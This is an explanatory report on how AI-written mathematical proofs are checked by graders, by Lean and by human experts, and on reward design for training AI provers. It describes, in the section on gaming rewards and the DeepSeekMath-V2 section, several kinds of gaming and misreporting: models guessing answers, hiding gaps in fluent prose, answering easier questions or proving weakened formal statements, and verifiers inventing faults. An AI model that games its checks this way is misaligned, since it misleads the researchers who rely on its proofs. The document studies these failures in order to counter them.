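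A grader can read almost any proof within minutes, but it may accept a false argument that sounds plausible. Lean doesn't have this weakness, and it checks even huge proofs quickly. According to HeadTopics, an independent checker called nanoda accepted the 17-million-line Riemann proof in about 28 minutes. Writing the Lean version takes much more time and computation. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *AIPROVER* that Claude took eleven days and six billion output tokens to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

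Lean also can't check a proof until someone has formalized it. By October 2, the best system had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. Jana and colleagues report that no model proves more than 20% of the theorems in ArXivLean, another collection of recent research results.

| | Human referee | Grader | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Many hours of a scarce expert's time | A small amount of computing | Little for the check, a lot for the formalization |
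| Speed | Often more than a year | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours for the check, days or more for a long formalization |
| Coverage | Anything a suitable expert agrees to read | Any prose proof | Only what someone has formalized |
| Typical errors | Missing assumptions and gaps that look routine | Plausible false arguments, misread questions | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

### When most candidates are wrong

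Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 candidate proofs and 10% of them are right. A grader accepts 90% of the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. The grader accepts 90 of the 100 right proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

The result depends heavily on how many candidates were right to begin with. This is the share of accepted proofs that are right, for a grader that accepts 90% of right proofs:

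| Candidates that are right | Grader accepts 10% of wrong proofs | Grader accepts 1% of wrong proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

So a grader that works well on textbook exercises can be nearly useless on open problems, even if it judges each proof just as accurately. The 10% in the example is close to real cases. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems and contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. That is about 18 manuscripts, or 9 families, per hundred problems.

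A system that can't solve a problem may still get a wrong proof accepted if it keeps submitting new ones. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong proofs will accept at least one out of ten about 65% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. Wrong proofs can also get accepted this way when developers use a grader's scores as a training reward.

Some graders do much better than the one in this example. QED's checkers accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. If most of the other 197 were wrong, a grader that accepts 10% of wrong proofs would have accepted nearly 20 of them.

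### Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that Feng and colleagues described in February 2026, uses a generator to write a solution and a verifier to check it. If the verifier finds a problem, a reviser changes the solution and the verifier checks it again. This continues until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset number of attempts. All three parts use the same base model, but the verifier doesn't see the chain of thought behind the solution.

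This design lets Aletheia report failure, and Feng and colleagues found that very useful when working with it. On PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those were right. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it returned 29 solutions, which scored 98.3% on average.

In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems that the Erdős problems website listed as open. It returned 212 answers that its verifier considered potentially correct, and mathematicians then read all of them:

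| Verdict | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically right, but for a question Erdős didn't mean | 50 |
| Right, and for the question he meant | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 68.5% were wrong and 31.5% were technically right, but only 6.5% of the 200 answered the intended question. These results are much worse than those on exercises, although the verifier worked the same way.

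Base rates could explain most of the drop. If about one candidate in 20 were right, a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would also accept a set of answers of which about 31.5% were right. But the verifier may also have judged research problems less accurately. Separating the two explanations would require grading the answers it rejected too. The base model was also substantially weaker than the one Google had a month later, so these percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

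The 50 answers to the wrong question would pass even a more careful check of the reasoning, because their reasoning is valid. When a problem was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that Erdős couldn't have meant it.

The audit also took a lot of human work. Aletheia produced its answers in a week. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, took until about December 21 to narrow down the list, and specialists then had to read what was left. Right answers also had to be checked against the literature. Nine of the 13 were already there, according to Feng and colleagues' table, while the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number as eight.

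Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems to Deep Think with the same base model. It solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison may overstate the benefit of Aletheia's loop, since the team chose these problems because Aletheia had solved them.

### Checking one step at a time

Graders may do better if they have to work through a proof in detail. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this with an agent that splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full. For every step, the agent records which statements come from the proof itself, which come from outside sources, and which are routine background. It requires a precise citation or a proof for every outside result.

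Each step of the proof starts as open and becomes verified when the agent has filled in the details, or flawed when the agent finds a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. Before rejecting the proof, the agent checks again whether the error is real or just a matter of wording. It accepts a proof only when every step is verified, and gives up after five rounds without progress.

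Sun used 21 AI-written proofs of problems from First Proof's first batch. Experts had already judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. For an invalid proof, a method got credit only if it also located an actual error. These are the averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof, with orders to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
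| Codex 5.4 checks one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

The step-level agent was the only one that never accepted an invalid proof. But simply checking the proofs sentence by sentence also gave 18 correct verdicts, so the detailed records seem to have changed which errors the agent made more than how many it made.

Ten proofs are also too few to show that the agent is safe. An agent that accepts 26% of invalid proofs would still have a 5% chance of rejecting ten in a row. At that error rate, if 10% of candidates are right as in the earlier example, only about a quarter of the proofs it accepts would be right. The three runs don't help much, because the agent gave the same verdict each time.

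Another problem is that the proofs and the experts' comments were public. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt asking it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that it had learned from the published material. If so, the models in his main test may have too.

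The agent's three wrong rejections came from unstated conventions. In one proof, the author assumed without saying so that a group was linear, as specialists in the area do. The agent didn't recognize the convention and didn't add the assumption, so it rejected the proof. An expert would find this annoying, but the same strictness reveals missing assumptions in published theorems.

### Finding errors and confirming them

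*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system based on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. One agent, the proposer, looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in smaller and smaller parts, and lists everything that might be wrong. A second agent, the validator, examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the validator confirms even one serious error.

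In a test with a single model, judging specific suspected errors worked better than judging whole proofs. The model's AUROC was 0.90 for suspected errors and 0.68 for whole proofs. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher rejection score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one, and guessing would score 0.5.

Nie and colleagues care most about not losing right proofs, which are rare in research. They therefore allow a grader to reject at most 5% of them and measure how many wrong proofs it can reject within that limit. They also give a formula for the number of proofs an expert has to read for each right one that the grader keeps. If p is the share of candidates that are right, r the share of wrong ones that the grader rejects, and k the share of right ones that it keeps, the number is

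1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p × k).

For the grader in the earlier example (p = 0.1, r = 0.9, k = 0.9), the formula gives 2, because half of the proofs it accepts are wrong. The table applies the formula to their results on research-level First Proof problems with the open model gpt-oss-120b. "Voting" means the model judges each proof many times and the system rejects the proof if enough verdicts are negative.

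| Grader | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs to read per right one, if 10% are right | Proofs to read per right one, if 1% are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 7.1 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 | 45 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 4.6 | 40 |

OSVerify saves an expert a lot of reading, but if only 1% of candidates are right, the expert still has to read at least 40 proofs to find a correct one. More voting stops helping after a certain point, because it only measures the model's judgment more precisely. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader, so the best models should reject more of the wrong proofs. But they set each grader's threshold using proofs whose correctness they already knew, and on new problems the same threshold might reject more than 5% of the right proofs.

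Some evidence also exists for stronger models, but only from selected cases. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. Liu, a co-author, describes a number theory draft that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. These examples show that the best models can miss real errors, but they don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms.

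Within days of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. About half the manuscripts were unverified at release, so these numbers may still grow.

Researchers could measure graders better with more realistic errors. Some tests use mistakes that researchers inserted into correct papers, and these mistakes can look unnatural. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces MathErrataBench, a test that starts from corrections mathematicians made to their own preprints.

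### What Lean leaves to the reader

In Lean, a theorem's statement is a type, which works like a specification, and a proof is an object that has to fit it. Lean turns the author's code into such an object, and its kernel checks that the object fits the type. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or add new axioms, so checking a proof also requires listing every assumption it depends on.

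Jana and colleagues separate four properties of a good formalization: Lean accepts the code, the proof has no gaps, the formal theorem means the same as the original, and the formal proof follows the original argument. A computer can check the first two mechanically. The other two need a judge, because checking them requires comparing code with prose.

A simple mistake can make a formal statement wrong. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "greater than N", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and the file could still be titled "Twin prime conjecture".

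Mistakes like this are common. Jana and colleagues cite a test called ShadowBench, in which the best agent produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements, but only 11.2% meant the same as the original. So more than four in five of the statements that compiled were wrong. Jana and colleagues also tested their own system, AIProver, as an add-on to the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code got the meaning right for 79.8% of problems within four attempts with AIProver, compared with 41.9% without it. They used a different set of problems, so the result doesn't show that AIProver would do as well on ShadowBench.

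People make these mistakes too. The 50 statements in the *Annals* dataset had been formalized and reviewed by hand, but the AI audit still found errors in 11 of them, so models can also help find wrong statements. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2.

Graders and Lean can also be combined. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) internally translates a user's prose proof into Lean and gives feedback in prose. In tests with 137 proofs, it rarely passed one that was wrong or incomplete. But it rejected more than a quarter of the 56 fully correct proofs, marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

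### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann proof

On November 12, eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a post called "...and the proof is checked in Lean" on his blog, the Xena Project. In it he set out four criteria for judging such a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied them to the Riemann proof in their joint statement of November 21, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. As the communities worded them, the criteria amount to these questions:

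| Question | What could be wrong | Riemann proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the formal statement right? | It may leave out a condition, as in the twin prime example | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Files may be missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A theorem with the right name may have different content | Two comparison tools found an exact match |
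| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checker may let a false proof through | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first answer is particularly strong because Alpöge and Claude used a statement that was already in Mathlib, so they couldn't have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The proof is far too long to read, but that doesn't matter for this question because people only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

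For the third question, the communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. They then used two tools, comparator and con-leche, to compare that statement with Alpöge's theorem. This check matters because code elsewhere in a huge library could change what a familiar name or symbol means.

Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times points out, but programmers have written versions of its kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All of these programs read an exported copy of the proof that can't run code, so a malicious program in the original files couldn't interfere with the check.

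Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker Con-leche took just over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, hit a computation limit on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. He also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis followed from the theorem, which is a good way to catch an error in the formal statement.

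The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof by November 21, but iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана: появилось подтверждение проверки доказательства Claude* (2026) reports that, in Sutherland's log, the kernel was still rechecking the full export on November 22. Sutherland may have been running his own check after others had finished theirs. The discrepancy matters little because the other checkers had already accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein also repeated the checks at Waterloo and found no errors, according to Techno-Science.

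The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families of functions that some mathematicians include in the generalized hypothesis. It also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

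### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both as a written proof and as a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they don't match. They argue that nobody can rely on the written proof just because the Lean version compiles. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

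In a much simpler example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although the polynomial equals 1 there. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. So the theorem is true and has a valid Lean proof, but the written proof is wrong. This is a natural outcome if a system revises its code until Lean accepts it, because Lean never compares the code with the prose.

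One mismatch between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof is in a lemma about solving Nφ = F for φ, where N is a kind of derivative and F is known. The written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean lemma uses m + 5. Both proofs need one extra derivative to control a division by small numbers. The written proof uses three more to make an infinite series converge, and the Lean proof uses four. Three are enough here, so the Lean proof seems to establish a weaker bound than it could have.

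The other mismatch is more substantial, and it occurs in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be equal. The written proof bounds a term involving pressure using only a measure of the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also includes a measure of how quickly that difference varies in space. The Lean proof reaches its bound by a different argument, and Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

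Neither mismatch affects the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't use the written versions of these bounds. They matter to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its lemmas. She has to check that lemma herself, as she would in any other paper. Liu describes the dispute as being over whether the formal *statement* matches the informal one, but these two examples concern only steps inside the proof.

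Buzzard's four questions wouldn't reveal either mismatch, since they are all about the theorem and its formal proof. The last of the four properties that Jana and colleagues list is that the formal proof follows the written one. They left it out of the reward for training AIProver because they don't know of a reliable way to check it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could do this translation perfectly. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. But their result is about the worst possible cases, so it doesn't rule out a translator that works well on ordinary papers, just as programmers can still show that a particular program stops.

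A newer Navier–Stokes claim is less certain. On November 20, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that a fluid's motion can break down even without an outside force. The proof comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote his notes later that month, nobody had checked the proof independently, and the numerical part wasn't public.

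## Rewarding proofs during training

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes in training. People can't read that many proofs, so the developer has to automate the checking. A checker that occasionally accepts wrong proofs can do more damage in training than when it sorts finished work, because training pushes the model towards writing the kind of wrong proof that passes.

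Litt's phrase "unclear rewards" could refer to the lack of a reliable way to score proofs, or to a reliable score that is zero for nearly every attempt.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one problem and each attempt gets a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The size of each push depends on a number called the advantage, for which *F-GRPO* (2026) gives this formula:

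A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt in 64 is right, it has an advantage of 7.9 and each of the 63 wrong ones has an advantage of −0.13.

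A rare success therefore has a lot of influence but is not a very dependable guide. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that the whole update then depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed, and that the signal is noisiest when success rates are close to zero. For example, the successful proof may contain a pointless detour, and training makes the detour more likely along with the rest of the proof.

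When only the outcome earns a reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) explains. If a ten-page proof has a fatal error on the last page, training also makes the nine good pages less likely.

### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n:

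| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 16 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 64 of them, there is a 94% chance that none succeeds and the group gives no signal. An even chance of at least one success would take about 690 attempts. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the same formula to show that easier problems need far fewer. With 16 attempts, the share of groups without a success falls from 18.5% to 2.8% when the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

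These empty groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* reports that in a training run with 16 attempts per problem, nearly 45% of groups contained no right answer early on, and about 35% had none at the end. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also give no signal. According to *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), both kinds become more frequent as training continues, because the model masters the easy problems and still fails the hard ones.

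*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's test performance and the share of problems it failed on every attempt. This doesn't show that the lack of signal from those problems held the model back, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

Long proofs increase the computation needed for all of this. Noam Brown of OpenAI pointed out in Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours also takes 1,500 hours. Training takes even more computation because it needs a group of attempts. Sixty-four such attempts would take 96,000 hours of running time. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the developer would need about 16 groups, or 1.5 million hours, to get one group that contains a success. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait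 but doesn't reduce the total computation.

One remedy is to stop comparing attempts with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every right attempt an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1, so a group of failures still changes the model. It also includes a proof that this change makes success slightly more likely on average. But making 64 wrong proofs less likely gives the model very little information about what a right one would look like. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) instead uses guidance from a teacher model when a whole group fails. That should help when the teacher can solve the problem, but nobody has such a teacher for an open problem.

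### How a model can game each reward

Developers have four main ways to score mathematical work, and a model can get a good score from each of them without producing the proof they wanted:

| Reward | What it measures | How a model can game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching final answer | Whether the answer equals the known one | Guess the answer, or reach it by a wrong argument |
| Grader with a rubric | Whether the proof convinces another model | Hide a gap in fluent prose, or answer an easier question |
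| Score for each step | Whether individual steps or lemmas are correct | Write many easy, correct steps that lead nowhere |
| Acceptance by Lean | Whether the code proves the formal statement | Prove an easier statement, if the model is allowed to write the statement itself |

In Epoch AI's test with the snail problem, Deep Think gave the right answer in four of ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong in all four. Training that rewards only correct final answers would have made that reasoning more likely.

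Using a grader is particularly risky on very hard problems. The grader from the earlier example accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, it will accept about six out of 64 attempts, and more than 99% of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. Even if it accepts only 1% of wrong proofs, about 92% of the accepted ones will be wrong. Such a problem would only waste computing time with an exact checker, but with the grader it trains the model to write wrong proofs that the grader accepts. A developer who relies on a grader has a good reason to leave out the hardest problems, which are the ones most like research.

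Lean avoids this, and it can also score parts of a proof. Earlier systems used Lean in training to check whole proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that rewards individual tactics, the commands that carry out the steps of a Lean proof. Correct early steps can therefore earn credit even if a later step is wrong. But Lean's acceptance of a step only shows that the step is valid, and a valid step may not help complete the proof.

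### Training a prover and its verifier together

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for training with a grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained with final-answer rewards had nearly reached the maximum score on contests that ask only for a number, but still wrote invalid proofs. These models also often accepted proofs with obvious flaws when asked to judge them.

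Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier by RL to list the issues in a proof and predict the mathematician's score. If the mathematician gave s and the verifier predicted s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

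The verifier could game this reward. If it gave a bad proof the right low score, it received full marks even when it had invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. (The ratings come from the meta-verifier that the verifier was trained to satisfy, so some of the rise may not be real.)

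Next, they trained the prover. It has to write a proof and then assess it in the same format as the verifier. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks, the rewards are:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Small errors | Small errors | 0.62 |
| Small errors | Complete | 0.50 |
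| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

This makes bluffing a bad strategy. If a proof is more likely to be fatally flawed than complete, the prover gets a higher reward on average for reporting the flaw. The scoring also partly solves the problem of groups in which every proof fails, because the prover gets 0.24 when it admits its errors and 0 when it bluffs. Training on such a group teaches the model to recognize a flawed proof, but not how to prove the theorem.

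As the prover improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the production of these examples by having the verifier examine each new proof many times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the most serious complaints, the proof gets the corresponding low score. If it confirms no complaints, the proof counts as complete. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and its scores agreed well with experts' scores in spot checks.

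If all these models overlook a mistake, the flawed proof could enter the training data labeled as correct, and the next verifier could learn to accept the same mistake. The spot checks help, but they may miss a rare type of error.

Human experts judged the final contest results, which matters because the prover had been trained to produce proofs that the verifier rated highly. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 reviews, and where it failed, it usually identified real faults in its own work. So the prover hadn't simply learned to write flawed proofs that its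 verifier would accept, at least on contest problems.

Later work has applied the same idea to more advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained by reinforcement learning, with a meta-verifier's score as the reward. The verifier reads each proof eight times and rejects it if any reading ends in a rejection. It scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that combines the share of relevant cases a checker catches with the share of its flags that are correct. This was substantially higher than GPT-5.5's score.

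The rule of eight can be very effective. If each reading accepts a certain bad proof 60% of the time, independently of the others, all eight accept it only 1.7% of the time. A good proof that each reading accepts 98% of the time still passes all eight 85% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect an error, all eight readings will miss it.

### Credit for useful lemmas

Shanghai AI Laboratory's agent Intern-S1-MO also learns from partial progress (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving*). It works on a problem in rounds. After each round it stores the lemmas it has found, with a confidence score for each, and it can use them in later rounds.

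To decide which rounds deserve credit, Gao and colleagues combine the lemmas from many attempts at the same problem into a graph. A lemma's value is the average value of the lemmas that attempts derived from it, so value passes back from completed proofs to the early steps. A lemma gets a high value if it often leads to a full proof and a low one if it leads nowhere, even if it is true. Each round gets the value of its best lemma, so padding it with trivial lemmas doesn't raise its value. However, if no attempt reaches a proof, there is no success to pass back.

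The final proof gets its reward from a process verifier, a model that looks for faulty steps. Its verdicts are noisy, so it checks each proof four times. Gao and colleagues didn't want to reward the plain share of checks passed, because a weak proof can pass one or two by luck. They treat a proof's quality as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and calculate how likely it is to be better than a proof that failed all four checks. The rewards they quote for zero and four passes, 0 and about 5.5, match the logarithm of the odds. On that reading, the whole scale is:

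| Checks passed | Chance of being better than a proof that failed all four | Reward | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 78% | 1.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.4 | 43% |
| 3 | 98% | 3.7 | 67% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 5.5 | 100% |

The plain share would give 25%, 50% and 75% in the middle rows, so the correction is fairly small. It also can't fix the reward for a wrong proof that passes all four checks. For problems with a known answer, Gao and colleagues give no reward if the final answer is wrong.

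They also measured what RL added to the rest of the system:

| Version | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2025 | CNMO 2025 (of 260 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round of reasoning | 70.8% | 81.9% | 178.0 |
| Full scaffold without RL | 89.1% | 94.0% | 215.2 |
| Full scaffold with RL | 95.0% | 96.6% | 232.4 |

RL accounts for between 18% and 32% of the improvement, depending on the contest, and the scaffold accounts for the rest. RL may have contributed more than these percentages suggest, because improvements get harder near the top of the scale. The system officially entered the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders gave it 102 out of 126 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 78. It scored 26 out of 35 on the five non-geometry IMO problems, with four tries at each.

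### Starting with easier problems

A developer can also avoid empty groups by choosing problems that suit the model's current ability. A curriculum starts with problems the model solves fairly often and adds harder ones as it improves. The model might at first solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, then once in 20 after learning from related problems. Gao and colleagues chose their training problems partly by how often an earlier model had solved them.

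If no suitable problems exist, the developer can make easier versions of a hard one, for example by adding an assumption, asking only for a special case or supplying part of the solution. In the earlier five-decision example, a blind attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so a group of 64 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time. If the problem includes the first two decisions, the chance rises to 1 in 64, and about 63% of groups contain a success. Once the model has learned the last three decisions, the developer can remove one hint and then the other.

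This works only if somebody knows the first two decisions. For an open problem, a developer can still train on special cases and related theorems, but nobody knows in advance whether those will lead to the full result.

### The Andrews–Curtis game

In *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024) studied the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open problem from 1965 that works like a puzzle. The puzzle starts with a pair of words made from x, y and their inverses. The player may invert a word, multiply it by the other word, or put a letter in front of it and that letter's inverse behind it. The goal is to reach the pair (x, y). According to the conjecture, this is always possible if setting both starting words equal to 1 forces x and y to equal 1.

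For example, the pair (xy, y) takes three moves. The player inverts the second word, multiplies the first word by it to get x, and inverts the second word again. But this version of the game allows 12 possible moves at each turn, so there are more than 10^21 sequences of only 20 moves. In certain families, the number of moves grows so fast that pairs with just 13 letters in total provably need at least 65,536 moves. The shortest open case, which corresponds to the equations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy, also has 13 letters, although it doesn't belong to those families.

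Shehper and colleagues trained a small neural network, not a language model, to play. It got 1,000 points for reaching the goal. For any other move, it lost one point per letter in the new pair, up to 10 points. This penalty was meant to favor shorter pairs, but it didn't distinguish between pairs with more than 10 letters. Removing the cap could be worse, because some solutions have to make the words much longer first.

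The test set contained 1,190 pairs. A simple search that always continues from the shortest pair found so far solved 533 of them. The RL agent solved 431 when it could make up to 200 moves, and the simple search also solved all of those. With a limit of 400 moves the agent solved 402, and with a limit of 2,000 it solved 219, although the 2,000-move run hadn't finished learning. A higher limit allows longer solutions, but it also makes it harder to work out which moves led to success.

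Gradually raising the limit from 200 moves to 1,200 worked better, and the best version of the agent solved two pairs that the simple search couldn't. After Shehper and colleagues removed redundant moves, the solutions had 195 and 381 moves. The pairs started with 17 and 19 letters and grew to 29 and 30 along the way.

Another remedy was to let the agent use a whole sequence of moves as a single move, much as a mathematician uses a lemma. Shehper and colleagues chose sequences that often appeared in the agent's own solutions, but the improvement was modest.

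In a follow-up, *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) used a better search program and solved 604 of the 1,190 pairs after examining at most 10,000 positions for each. Raising the limit to a million positions solved only 36 more, and raising it to ten million solved none of the remaining 550. An ordinary curriculum fails here because nearly all the pairs are either easy or out of reach, with hardly any in between for an agent to learn from.

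Fagan and colleagues made more problems by taking pairs they could already solve and replacing x and y throughout with other suitable words. The old solution still works after the same replacement, but short solutions often have to make the words much longer first, so the new pair can be much harder. With this method and a game in which one program makes problems for another, they produced more than 1.1 million hard pairs with known solutions. Making problems by playing random moves from the goal doesn't help, because the simple search quickly solves them, and random moves from a hard pair tend to lead straight back to it.

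Much of the progress came from a better choice of moves. In a substitution move, the player inserts one word into the other at a point where some letters cancel. With this move, the simple search examined at most 614 positions to solve any pair that had previously taken up to a million. Together, these methods solved more than 100 previously open pairs from the original set. But people chose the substitution move, and an ordinary search program that doesn't learn also got much of the benefit. The agents were also tiny compared with language models, which can suggest a new kind of move in words. The study is better evidence about how rare rewards affect training than about what the models of late 2026 can do.

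### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has said more about its aims than its methods. According to Willison, Brown wrote after the 2025 IMO that the company had new techniques that made models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. Alex Wei said on the podcast that early progress on such tasks persuaded the team to continue. The team chose not to use Lean because informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than formalization does.

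They also said that the system used several agents in parallel, but Brown declined to describe the techniques in detail. OpenAI didn't explain in these interviews how it computed the reward for a proof or prevented the model from gaming that reward. It doesn't seem to have published how it trained the model behind its Navier–Stokes result either.

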